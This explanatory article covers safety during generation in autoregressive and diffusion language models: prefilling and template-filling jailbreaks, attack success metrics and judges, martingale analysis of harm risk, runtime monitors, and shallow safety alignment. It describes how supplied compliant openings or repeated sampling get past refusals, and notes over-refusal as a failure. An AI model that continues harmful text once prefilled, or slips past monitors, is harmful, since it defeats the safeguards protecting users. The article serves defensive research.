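# Trajectory-aware alignment: keeping language models safe at every step of generation

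## How does a language model build a response step by step?

Trajectory-aware alignment is the attempt to keep a language model safe at every step of writing a response, by training the model or controlling how it generates text. A language model builds a response through a series of partial responses, from an empty or blank start to the finished text. This series is called its generation trajectory. Safety training mostly uses whole responses, pairing harmful requests with refusals. A model trained this way can refuse reliably at the first step and still produce unsafe text at a later one, for instance when someone else has written the first few words of its answer. The term comes from the future directions that Singh (2026) listed in *Re-Mask and Redirect*, but it covers methods from several lines of work, most of which do not use the term.

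### Left to right

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 100,000 entries. Given some text, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. An autoregressive model does this for one position, the next one on the right. A decoder, the procedure that turns probabilities into text, then picks a token. It can take the most probable one (greedy decoding), or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature that controls how often the draw departs from the favourites. The decoder appends the token and the network runs again on the longer text. Leaving out the prompt, the probability of a response of n tokens is

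p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Each factor depends on all the tokens to the left and on none to the right. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, still describe modern large language models as predominantly of this kind.

Commitment is the moment a decoder fixes a token at a position, so that later steps treat it as given. In an autoregressive model, the fifth commitment always lands on the fifth position, so there is no need to distinguish when a token is fixed from where it is in the text. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Token Positions* that diffusion models can fix tokens in a different order from their positions, and a good deal of the safety research on those models depends on this difference.

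### Filling in a masked row

A masked diffusion model starts from a row of mask symbols, which are placeholders for tokens not yet chosen, and fills them in over several denoising steps. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made the approach familiar at scale with LLaDA, the model they introduced in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. For each example of ordinary text, they drew a number t between 0 and 1, masked each token with probability t, and trained the network to predict the missing tokens. Because t varies, the network is trained on text with a single gap as well as text that is nearly all gaps. When they later fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, they masked only the response.

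Generation reverses the masking process. It starts with the user's prompt followed by a row of masked positions, whose length the operator has chosen in advance. At each step, the network predicts a token for every masked position at once, using the prompt and any tokens already filled in on either side. The decoder keeps the predictions at a few positions and discards the rest. At the next step, the network predicts the remaining positions again, using the newly added tokens as well.

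Wang and colleagues write the update compactly. Let M be the set of positions still masked, C the part of M that the decoder selects at this step, and x̂ᵢ the most probable token at position i. Then

new xᵢ = x̂ᵢ if i is in C

new xᵢ = old xᵢ if i is not in C

Each selected position takes its predicted token, and every other position stays the same. Because C contains only masked positions, the rule never changes a token once it is in place, and M can only shrink. This property, called permanent commitment, comes from the decoding rule. The network itself could still predict a new token for a filled position. Left-to-right writing is the special case in which C always consists of the leftmost masked position.

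The rule doesn't specify how many positions to select, or which ones. LLaDA uses a schedule to set the number. Time runs from t = 1, when every position is masked, to t = 0, when none is. In a step from t to a smaller value s, each masked position stays masked with probability s/t. With three equal steps, on average two thirds of the positions are still masked after the first step, one third after the second, and none after the third.

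In theory, the decoder should choose at random which positions to fill at each step. In practice, decoders mostly choose by confidence, meaning the probability that the network gives to its own top prediction. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the LLaDA base model (before instruction tuning) got 52.3% right with random selection and 64.7% when the decoder committed the most confident predictions first. A common variant commits every prediction above a confidence threshold, up to a cap per step (*Targeted Remasking*, 2026). *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) lists several other orders, including right to left and an entropy rule that fills the positions with the least uncertainty first.

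Papers use "remasking" for two different operations. Nie and colleagues' selection rule, "low-confidence remasking", remasks only positions whose predictions the decoder has just declined to keep. *NAVIRA* (2026) confirms that the usual decoders return only tokens from the current step to the masked state and leave earlier tokens fixed. *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines remasking more strictly, as a change from an actual token back to the mask.

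### Six positions in three steps

Suppose the row has six positions, the decoder commits the two most confident predictions at each step, and the model should decline the request. The probabilities below are invented. A square marks a masked position, and bold marks the predictions the decoder commits.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ |
| Step 1, predictions | Sure (0.34) | , (0.58) | I (0.61) | **can't (0.88)** | help (0.66) | **. (0.93)** |
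| After step 1 | □ | □ | □ | can't | □ | . |
| Step 2, predictions | Sorry (0.71) | , (0.74) | **I (0.95)** | can't | **help (0.90)** | . |
| After step 2 | □ | □ | I | can't | help | . |
| Step 3, predictions | **Sorry (0.89)** | **, (0.96)** | I | can't | help | . |
| After step 3 | Sorry | , | I | can't | help | . |

The response reads "Sorry, I can't help." The decoder fixed positions 4 and 6 first, then 3 and 5, then 1 and 2, so the first word was among the last to be fixed. At step 1 the network slightly favoured "Sure" for position 1, but the decoder did not commit it, and once "can't" was fixed at position 4, "Sorry" became the better fit. If the decoder had committed a compliant word in the middle of the response at step 1, the later predictions would have adjusted to that word instead. A greedy autoregressive decoder with the same initial preference for "Sure" would have written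 it at the first step and continued from there.

Committing two tokens at once risks a mismatch between them, because the network predicts each position separately. In an example from *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2025), a sentence could begin "They sell" or "She sells", but a decoder that fills both positions in the same step can produce "She sell". If commitment is permanent, the decoder can't correct the mistake. Wang, Schiff and colleagues describe a decoded token as "locked-in", a limitation that masked diffusion shares with autoregressive generation. Their sampler removes this limitation by giving every filled position some chance of being masked again. Later decoders also revise committed tokens, including the small trained policy in *ReMaRL* (Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues, 2026), but permanent commitment remains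 the default in LLaDA and related models.

### Blocks, and the usual research models

Pure confidence-based selection worked badly for the instruction-tuned version of LLaDA, which scored only 12.9% on GSM8K with it. The model's fine-tuning data had padded short responses with end-of-text tokens, so it put far too many of them in its answers. Nie and colleagues fixed this by dividing the 512-position row into blocks of 32 and finishing each block before starting the next, with confidence-based selection inside each block. Accuracy rose to 73.8%. Blocks made almost no difference for the base model (64.4% against 64.7%), which had not been trained on such padding.

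Generation in blocks is thus a compromise, with the blocks filled from left to right and the positions within each block filled in any order. Block length determines how close this is to strict left-to-right generation, and it varies a lot. In their benchmark runs, Nie and colleagues used blocks of 8 positions on GSM8K and a single block of 256 on a harder mathematics set. With blocks of 8, the decoder fills in the opening words of an answer before anything further along, whereas with a single block it can fill in the end first. Two safety studies of LLaDA may therefore involve rather different trajectories, so it is worth checking the block length before comparing them.

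LLaDA has 8 billion parameters, and Nie and colleagues trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens and then on 4.5 million prompt-and-response pairs. The other standard test subject is Dream, which Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) presented in *Dream 7B*. They started from the weights of an existing autoregressive model, Qwen2.5-7B, and continued training with the masked objective on 580 billion tokens. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0*, but safety researchers often use LLaDA and Dream, which are open and take little compute to run. Jeung and colleagues note that neither model's alignment pipeline is public, so outsiders can measure how these models refuse but don't know exactly how they were trained to do so.

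### Refusal training and prefilling

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In the simplest version, developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. In others, they train it on preferences between a better and a worse response. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, describe the result as a refusal mechanism, which identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. The refusals are worded very uniformly. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang and colleagues found that 97.44% of the safe responses LLaDA gave on one test set followed the pattern of "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that". This makes it easier to watch a refusal form during generation, but people are also tempted to detect refusals by searching for the word "sorry".

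A test that only submits a request and reads the answer always starts at the beginning of the trajectory. To test a model from a later point, researchers use prefilling, in which they supply the opening of the model's response and let the model continue from it. An autoregressive model can only append tokens, so the supplied text has to come first. A diffusion model accepts supplied tokens anywhere in the row, and Wang and colleagues use this to vary the position of a fixed phrase while always committing it at the very beginning of generation. DIJA, a test used in many diffusion studies, has the model fill gaps in a supplied template.

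### Counting failures

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. A judge labels each response to a set of n harmful test requests with c = 1 if it is harmful and c = 0 if not, and

ASR = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

so lower is safer. The judge is nearly always a program. It may search for refusal phrases, or it may be a classifier trained for the purpose or a general language model with written instructions.

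HarmBench supplies 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, and a judge that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B. The judge counts a response as a success if the model tries to carry out the harmful behaviour, even if the result doesn't work. A malicious program with a bug in it still scores 1, because HarmBench measures the model's safeguards separately from its competence. Mazeika and colleagues found that many earlier judges were unreliable on responses that refuse at first and then comply. They also found that, under older phrase-matching measures, the number of tokens a tester lets the model generate could change the attack success rate by up to 30%, so HarmBench fixes the limit at 512 tokens.

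Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted to know instead whether a response would be of any use to someone with bad intentions. Their set has 313 prompts, and their judge gives a graded score:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a vague answer with no useful content. Phrase-matching overstated harmfulness by 0.484 on the same scale compared with the median of five human raters, while the StrongREJECT judge was off by 0.012.

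JailbreakBench, from Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), is smaller, with 100 harmful requests, but it pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic. The harmless requests test for over-refusal, which is refusing requests that are safe to answer. Without such a test, a model that refused everything would look perfect. Chao and colleagues also compared six judges with expert labels on 300 examples. Agreement ranged from 56.0% for phrase-matching to 90.7% for Llama 3 70B with a suitable prompt. Llama Guard, a small dedicated safety classifier, missed 60.9% of the harmful responses, but its second version missed 10.9%. Wang and colleagues judge responses with the third version, which the comparison did not include.

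The choice of judge can determine the measured ASR. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored eight test methods with three judges. For one method, the average ASR was 96.0% by phrase-matching and 2.7% by a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions. Many responses contained no refusal phrase but did not answer the request either. Comparing ASRs from different papers is therefore of little use unless the papers used the same judge.

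The chance of getting at least one harmful response also rises with the number of attempts. When the decoder draws tokens at random, each response is one of many trajectories the model could have followed. If each attempt has an independent chance p of ending in a harmful response, the chance of at least one in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, which is about 60% when p is 1% and K is 90. Nguyen and colleagues tested repeated sampling on Llama 2 7B with 50 plainly worded harmful requests. In the baseline run, the language-model judge counted no response as harmful. After 100 responses to each request, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, it found at least one harmful response for half of the requests. The 50% is a rough figure because some of the sampled text was incoherent or off the subject, and nobody checked the judge against human labels in this experiment.

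## What does it mean for safety to be monotonic during generation?

A quantity is monotonic if it only moves in one direction. During generation, "monotonic safety" could mean that the decoder never takes back a token, that the model never abandons a refusal, or that the probability of a harmful ending never increases. A decoder can have any one of these properties without the other two. A model that samples its tokens in the ordinary way has the third property only when the outcome, harmful or not, is certain from the start.

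### Three properties

The state after k steps, sₖ, consists of the prompt, the partial response and anything else that affects what the decoder does next, such as the step number. Mₖ is the set of positions still masked after k steps.

In this notation, permanent commitment means that

Mₖ₊₁ ⊆ Mₖ, and xᵢ stays the same for every i outside Mₖ

Some models build this into the network as well as the decoder. In *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2024), the network copies any token already in place to its output, which the paper calls "carry-over unmasking". The rule applies regardless of what a token means, so it preserves harmful tokens as well as refusals. *Empowering Masked Diffusion Models to Self-Correct with Leave-One-Out Transformers* (2026) warns that ordinary mistakes may also spread through later steps. Uniform diffusion, which corrupts its training text with random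 tokens instead of masks, allows tokens to be revised.

Absorbing refusal is the property that a model which has begun to refuse continues to refuse until the response ends. If R is the set of states in which a refusal has begun and still stands, then

P(sₖ₊₁ is in R, given that sₖ is in R) = 1

The term "absorbing" comes from Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. An absorbing state is one that the chain never leaves. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (Kao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) first assumes that refusal is absorbing, then relaxes this to "δ-absorbing", where the chance of leaving the refusal at each step is at most δ. The paper proves that, in a simplified model of fine-tuning, enough training steps achieve this for any δ above zero. Its worked example uses δ = 0.01, which guarantees only about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰)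 that a refusal continues unbroken for another 100 tokens.

A diffusion model also requires a rule for when a refusal has begun. Wang and colleagues tracked the first 16 response positions and found refusal tokens among the network's candidate predictions whether or not the finished response was safe, but the decoder often never committed them. R therefore has to depend on committed tokens. Otherwise, many unsafe responses would count as refusals that the model abandoned.

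For non-increasing risk, let h(s) be the chance, given state s, that the finished response is harmful. The property is

h(sₖ₊₁) ≤ h(sₖ) at every step of every possible trajectory

Before the first token, h is the probability that *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) tries to bound for a given prompt. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) estimated something close to it by following only the most probable continuations. The four models it tested produced no harmful response to any of 100 JailbreakBench requests with greedy decoding, but the estimated probability of harm under sampling was 0.004 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. So h depends on the decoder and the judge as well as the model. Greedy decoding involves no chance, so h is 0 or 1 from the first step.

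Three small cases are enough to separate the properties.

- A left-to-right model writes "I can't help with that. However," and then complies. Every token stays in place, but the refusal ends at "However" and h jumps.
- A decoder that can revise its text never lets a refusal lapse, though it may reword "Sorry" as "I'm sorry". On another run it commits "Sure" first, and h rises before any refusal has begun.
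- A user asks how to kill a frozen process on a computer. The model begins with "I can't", the decoder masks those words again, and the finished text gives the command. No possible ending is harmful, so h is 0 throughout.

| Case | Permanent commitment | Absorbing refusal | Non-increasing risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, then complies | yes | no | no |
| Keeps every refusal, but can revise and can open with "Sure" | no | yes | no |
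| Drops a mistaken refusal | no | no | yes |

Each case has exactly one of the properties, so none of them implies another. Permanent commitment and absorbing refusal together don't guarantee the risk property either, since a left-to-right model that never abandons a refusal can still open with "Sure". The frozen process also shows that absorbing refusal makes an over-refusal permanent.

A refusal can also come too late. A diffusion decoder might commit part of a working recipe in the middle of the response before it commits "I'm sorry" at the beginning. A partial response that already contains compliant or harmful tokens is called a contaminated state. If commitment is permanent, those tokens stay even if the model refuses in the rest of the response.

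### Why risk stays level on average

From state s, suppose the sampler moves to each possible next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s). Any harmful ending has to go through one of those next states, so

h(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · h(s′)

where the sum runs over all the possible next states. The right-hand side is the expected next value of h, and it equals the current value. A process with this property is called a martingale. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) contains the general result for the probability of an event given the current state of a Markov chain. Nothing in the argument depends on writing from left to right. It requires only that the same sampler and the same judge apply until the end.

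Now suppose that h never rises. Then the values being averaged are all at most h(s), and their average is h(s), so they must all equal h(s). The same argument applies at every later step, so h never changes during generation. Once the response is finished, the judge's label makes h either 0 or 1, so h must have had that value from the start.

Real models often start in between. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) sampled 10,000 responses to each StrongREJECT request and found that the probability of harm was low but above zero for many requests. On such a request, risk must rise during every harmful response, because h starts low and ends at 1.

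A martingale that starts at h₀ and never goes below zero has at most an h₀/c chance of ever reaching c, which limits how often large rises happen. If the starting risk is 0.10, at most 20% of responses ever reach an h of 0.5 or more. If a monitor measured h exactly and stopped these responses at that point, at least half of them would otherwise have ended in harm.

Take a single step from h = 0.10. With probability 0.9 the next token lowers h to 0.02, and with probability 0.1 it raises h to 0.82. The expected next value is

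0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.018 + 0.082 = 0.10

Nine times out of ten the response looks safer after this step, and in the tenth case it looks less safe by enough to cancel out those gains. A jump of this size on one token is plausible. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) reports that when many completions were sampled from successive points in a response, the distribution of final outcomes sometimes changed dramatically from one point to the next. The experiment measured outcomes such as answers to multiple-choice questions and did not measure harm.

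### Rejecting the risky branch

Suppose the decoder rejects the 0.82 branch and draws again until it gets the other one. The next value of h is then always 0.02. This doesn't contradict the martingale result, because the sampler has changed. Under the new sampler, the risk was already 0.02 before the step and stays there, so the improvement came from adopting the rejection rule. Anyone who says that risk never rises during generation therefore has to specify which sampler h refers to, and the claim is informative only if h refers to the original sampler.

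The intervention needs little extra sampling in this example, taking 1/0.9, or about 1.11, draws on average. It also discards some harmless responses, since the rejected branch would have ended harmlessly 18% of the time. These make up 1.8% of everything the original model would have written. If the decoder can redraw only once and must accept the result, it still enters the risky branch 1% of the time, and the expected risk is 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.82 = 0.028.

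That weaker rule lowers the risk on average but lets it rise on some trajectories. A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value is never above its current one, and engineers use such functions to certify control systems. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds only for the model of the world the designers assumed, and proposes a monitor that raises an alarm when the expected decrease stops. A risk estimate fitted to one set of prompts would have the same weakness when users write very different prompts.

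In theory, if h is exact, a decoder can make every response that starts with a risk below 1 end harmlessly by rejecting any token that would increase the risk. The decoder never gets stuck, because the average risk over next tokens equals the current risk, so at least one available token must be no riskier. The response ends harmlessly because the final value of h must be 0 or 1 and can't exceed the starting value.

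The catch is that computing h exactly means knowing how every possible response would end. Nazeri and colleagues put the number of possible responses at roughly the vocabulary size raised to the power of the response length. Sampling is the obvious substitute, and the statistical interval they use gives an idea of the cost. If n sampled completions contain no harmful one, the upper limit on h at confidence 1 − α is

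1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

With 1,000 clean samples and 99% confidence, the limit is about 0.5%. Repeating this at each of 512 steps would take over half a million completions for a single response, even if the decoder checked only one candidate token per step.

Practical systems use a trained estimate instead. StreamGuard, the guard in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), forecasts how harmful the likely continuations of a partial response are. It intervened on time more often, and missed fewer unsafe responses, than a comparable guard trained to recognise the point where a violation occurs. But neither of the guarantees above holds for an estimate. Every available token may raise the estimated risk, and a response can turn harmful while the estimate stays flat.

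Refusing every increase is also stricter than necessary. It would block a token that moves h from 0.020 to 0.021, although almost every response from there is harmless. A less strict ideal is to sample from the model's own responses on condition that they end harmlessly. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) gives the mathematics for a related problem, forcing a model to write valid code or data. The decoder multiplies each token's probability by the chance of a good ending after that token, divided by the chance before it. In the running example, the safe branch gets 0.9 × 0.98/0.90 = 0.98 and the risky one gets 0.1 × 0.18/0.90 = 0.02. The decoder still enters the risky branch occasionally, but it then steers towards a harmless ending.

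Blocking bad tokens one at a time gives a different result. In an example from Alpay and Senturk, the only valid outputs are "a" and "ba", and the model starts with "b" 40% of the time. A decoder that blocks only dead ends still starts with "b" 40% of the time, because "b" can lead to a valid output. But without the decoder's intervention, the model rarely continues from "b" in a valid way, so only about 6% of its valid outputs start with "b". Similarly, a token filter could make every response harmless but cause the model to write things it would otherwise hardly ever have written. Decoders built on barrier functions or safety budgets are other attempts to turn a risk estimate into a rule for choosing tokens.

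### What a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists studied a general version of this problem long before language models. They asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's actions one at a time and can intervene.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) distinguishes safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property, in this technical sense, is a rule that some "bad thing" never happens, where the bad thing can't be remedied later. Formally, if an execution breaks the rule, then there is some step i such that no continuation of its first i steps obeys the rule. A liveness property is a rule that something good eventually happens, where any partial execution can be continued so that it does. The paper proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a chatbot, "never reveal the password" is a safety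 property and "eventually answer the question" is a liveness property.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that can only halt a program that is about to break a rule, such as a rule against sending messages after reading a file. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has no information about what the program will do later, so it must stop any run that currently breaks the rule, even one that was about to correct the violation. He also noted that a monitor for a stricter rule automatically enforces any looser one, and that the strictest rule forbids every execution. A chatbot that refuses every request is like a monitor enforcing that strictest rule.

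Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, gave monitors more powers. Each kind in the table has a rough counterpart in text generation.

| Monitor | What it can do to a program | Counterpart for a response |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Halt it | End the response before the offending token |
| Suppression automaton | Halt it or drop single actions | Discard a proposed token, or withhold a sentence from the user |
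| Insertion automaton | Halt it or add actions | Write a refusal or a warning into the response |
| Edit automaton | All of these | Hold back a draft, then release, change or replace it |

They judged monitors by soundness, meaning that the output always obeys the rule, and transparency, meaning that the monitor doesn't change the meaning of runs that already obey it. How much the extra powers help depends on whether the monitor may delay its output. If it has to pass on each acceptable action before it looks at the next, and the program could do anything, all four kinds of monitor enforce exactly the safety properties. If it may delay, an edit automaton can enforce any rule that a computer can check on a finished sequence. It holds actions back until the sequence so far obeys the rule, then releases them. In their market example, a customer takes apples before paying, and the monitor holds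 back that action until the payment arrives, then releases both together.

In this theory, the monitor edits a sequence of actions that the program was going to attempt anyway. But a language model reads the edited text and continues from it, so an inserted refusal also changes the probabilities of everything that follows. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses this feedback for agents that use tools such as email and payments. When blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, error rates measured on unmonitored runs may not predict how the monitored system performs.

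### How well text fits the theory

Nazeri and colleagues apply the idea of an irremediable violation to text by assuming that once a partial response is harmful, every continuation of it is harmful too. This makes harm absorbing, with h fixed at 1 from that point on. The assumption is reasonable for dangerous instructions, since a warning at the end doesn't remove the instructions. It is much less reasonable for false medical advice, because the next sentence may say that the advice is a common myth.

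Even simple pattern matching has this problem. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) presents a monitor for text that a service sends to the user in pieces. Suppose the monitor is looking for the whole word "color". The piece "color" matches, but if the next piece starts with "s", the word becomes "colors" and the match disappears. The monitor therefore treats a match at the end of the text as provisional until the next character arrives. If a provisional match completes a forbidden combination, however, the monitor blocks the piece immediately.

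Harm is also a matter of degree, but the theory needs an identifiable point at which the bad thing happens, which a threshold can provide. *Estimating Tail Risks*, for example, counts a response as harmful when the StrongREJECT judge scores it at 0.75 or more. But the score of a growing response can cross the threshold and then fall back as text is added. A monitor can fix this by making its first alarm final, which makes the rule a safety property by construction. It will then also block responses whose next sentence would have brought the score back below the threshold. The martingale argument doesn't need this fix, because the expected final score is also a martingale.

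Some harm appears only when harmless pieces come together. To catch this within one response, a monitor mainly needs to keep track of what has already appeared. Each rule in Frost's system consists of two patterns that are allowed separately. Once the first has appeared, the monitor withholds the piece of text that would complete the second. In tests with over 100,000 ways of splitting texts into pieces, it always made the same decision as a slower program that rescanned the whole text each time. Frost notes that this shows the monitor follows its rules exactly, but not whether the rules cover the harm that matters. If the pieces are spread over separate conversations, a monitor of the kind Schneider analysed can't catch the harm, because it checks one execution at a time and no single conversation breaks the rule.

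Context causes a similar difficulty. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor may be unable to enforce rules that depend on facts outside the sequence of actions. One of Ray's policies forbids emailing personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list, so whether a paragraph violates the policy can depend on the recipient. Checking the list is easy, but deciding whether the paragraph contains personal information takes a judge that can be wrong. If it is wrong, the monitor enforces the judge's version of the rule, even if the proof is sound.

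The edit automaton fits best where the system can still withdraw text. It can't change an action after releasing it, and a chatbot reaches the same point when the user sees the words. The decoder may commit to them much earlier. A service that holds back the whole response can let the risk rise and fall in the draft, check the finished text, and send a refusal if necessary. This delays the response, and the check is still only as reliable as the judge that performs it. The delay may matter less for diffusion models, since the words in a block don't form readable text until most of the gaps are filled.

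The difference between drafting and releasing is even greater when the decoder can remask committed tokens. If it can replace any token, it can repair any draft, so "the finished response will be harmless" behaves like a liveness property until release. When commitment is permanent, a draft can become impossible to repair long before anyone reads it.

An agent that acts while it writes can withdraw less than one that only writes. Ray proves that a monitor which must allow or block each irreversible action immediately can enforce only safety properties, which are strictly fewer rules than an edit automaton can enforce. His example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives, but the monitor can't, because it can't hold back money that has already been sent.

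## Why does refusal weaken once a response is under way?

Refusal training changes the first few words of a response far more than the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this pattern "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, and most later work on the question starts from their measurements. A model with this weakness declines a harmful request because it is very likely to begin with a refusal. If the response begins some other way, the model continues it much as it would have before safety training.

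### Measuring the depth of alignment

Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained chat models with their base models, which had only learned to predict text. Given the same harmful request and the same first k − 1 tokens of an answer, each model assigns a probability to every possible k-th token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

KL = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

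Here p(v) is the aligned model's probability for token v, q(v) is the base model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical.

As an invented example, suppose the first token can only be "I" or "Sure". The aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the base model gives them 0.10 and 0.90, so the divergence between the models is about 2.0. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the aligned model might give two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, while the base model gives them 0.50 each. The divergence is then only 0.02.

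Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo answer the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark, then measured the divergence on its answers. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Because the answers were harmful, every later position was a contaminated state, so the low divergence there means that safety training had hardly changed how the models continue harmful text.

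KL divergence measures how much the predictions changed, but not whether they became safer. It may also fall for an unrelated reason, because later in a text there are fewer sensible next words for the two models to disagree about. The prefilling results are more direct evidence. As Qi and colleagues supplied more tokens of the harmful answer, the aligned models' attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

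*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds the evidence compatible with shallow alignment in selected models, but says it doesn't establish that training after the base stage affects only style. Qi and colleagues also took their measurements on models that are now old. Even so, *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) describes current alignment as shallow. It uses the early concentration by having the model commit to an explicit decision before it replies. Overwriting that decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the replacement.

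### A refusal opening is a shortcut

The chat models usually began their refusals with one of a few phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the HEx-PHI instructions, and the Gemma chat model opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%.

Qi and colleagues then started the base models' responses with a refusal. These models had no safety training. When the response began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. "I apologize" alone lowered both to about 14%. Base models have learned from ordinary text that people who start to refuse usually go on refusing. Safety training can therefore produce most of the desired behaviour by making the opening more likely.

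The usual training methods do little to teach a model to refuse after it has begun to comply. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example responses, and people don't naturally write examples that start to help with a crime and then decline. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded or penalised for its own responses, so once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening to penalise.

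### Where the training signal goes

Later papers have tried to derive this from the mathematics of training. Training changes a network's weights by following a gradient, which combines a push from every token in the training text. If the model gives a token probability p, the push on that token's raw score (its logit) is 1 − p. The push is therefore 0.95 if the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 as the first word of a refusal, but only 0.01 if it gives "request" a probability of 0.99 after "I cannot fulfil your".

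Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turn this into a theorem. They assume that, from some position onwards, the base model gives each next token of the training response a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of the model's predictions at those positions is then smaller than

C · √(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the weights can affect the logits. The result applies at the start of training, both to supervised fine-tuning and to a common form of preference training.

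It is less clear whether real models satisfy the assumption. Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama base models on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The mean probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but they describe values around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text. With ε = 0.5 the bound equals C, which holds for any model at any position, so it no longer implies a small gradient. The average may combine many near-certain tokens with a few open choices, in which case most later tokens would still contribute little. Lyu and colleagues present the measurements as support for a weaker version of the assumption.

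Qi and colleagues measured gradients while harmful fine-tuning was undoing a model's safety training, and found that they were much larger for the first few tokens. The aligned model had assigned low probability to the start of a compliant answer, but not to the tokens that followed.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, likewise attribute shallow alignment to a training signal that weakens over the course of the response. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) attributes the problem partly to how similar refusals are. A model can learn the refusal formula from superficial cues, and then little error remains from which it can learn what makes a request harmful. Answers to mathematics problems vary more, so the errors persist longer. The paper calls this analysis heuristic. If it is right, more varied refusals should produce deeper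 learning.

A different argument applies when training penalises harmful outcomes. Young (2026) proves in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* that the gradient at a position is the covariance between the expected harm after the next token (h in the martingale argument) and that token's score function, the gradient of its log-probability. The score function averages to zero over the possible next tokens, so if they all lead to the same h, the position contributes nothing to the training gradient.

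In the earlier example, the safe branch has h = 0.02 and the risky one has h = 0.82. If the model chooses the risky token with probability 0.1, the push on that token's logit is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.82 − 0.02) = 0.072. If both tokens led to h = 0.02, the push would be zero. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point after which the outcome no longer varies, and positions beyond it receive no training signal.

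The average also depends on how often the model reaches each state. After "Sure, here is", a model might still refuse, so h could vary a good deal between next tokens. But if only one training response in ten thousand opens that way, this state has almost no weight in the average. This makes the point about reinforcement learning more exact, and it suggests training the model on responses that start harmfully and then return to a refusal, as Qi and colleagues did.

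The Markov-chain account leaves out this return. Kao and colleagues use "safety depth" for the position at which a training response declines, and ask how training can make the refusal absorbing from there. A shallowly aligned model may already come close to that. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, the aligned models gave no harmful responses after any of the supplied refusal openings. The models failed in contaminated states, which the absorbing property doesn't protect because they are not refusal states.

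### Early steps in diffusion models

A diffusion model may not generate the start of the text first, so its alignment could be shallow in either generation order or text position. Jeung and colleagues separated the two by repeating the KL measurement on LLaDA with three decoding orders: left to right, most confident first, and random. They took 150 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, with harmful answers written by the LLaDA base model, and revealed each answer one token at a time. At each step, they compared the aligned and base models' predictions for the position about to be filled.

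The divergence started high and fell quickly under all three orders, for both aligned versions tested. The number of tokens already in place can explain this fall, but position alone can't, because the random order scatters the first revealed tokens over the whole response. However, extra context makes missing tokens easier to predict in any text, harmful or harmless, and these curves cover only harmful answers. A matching curve for harmless answers would show how much of the fall is related to safety.

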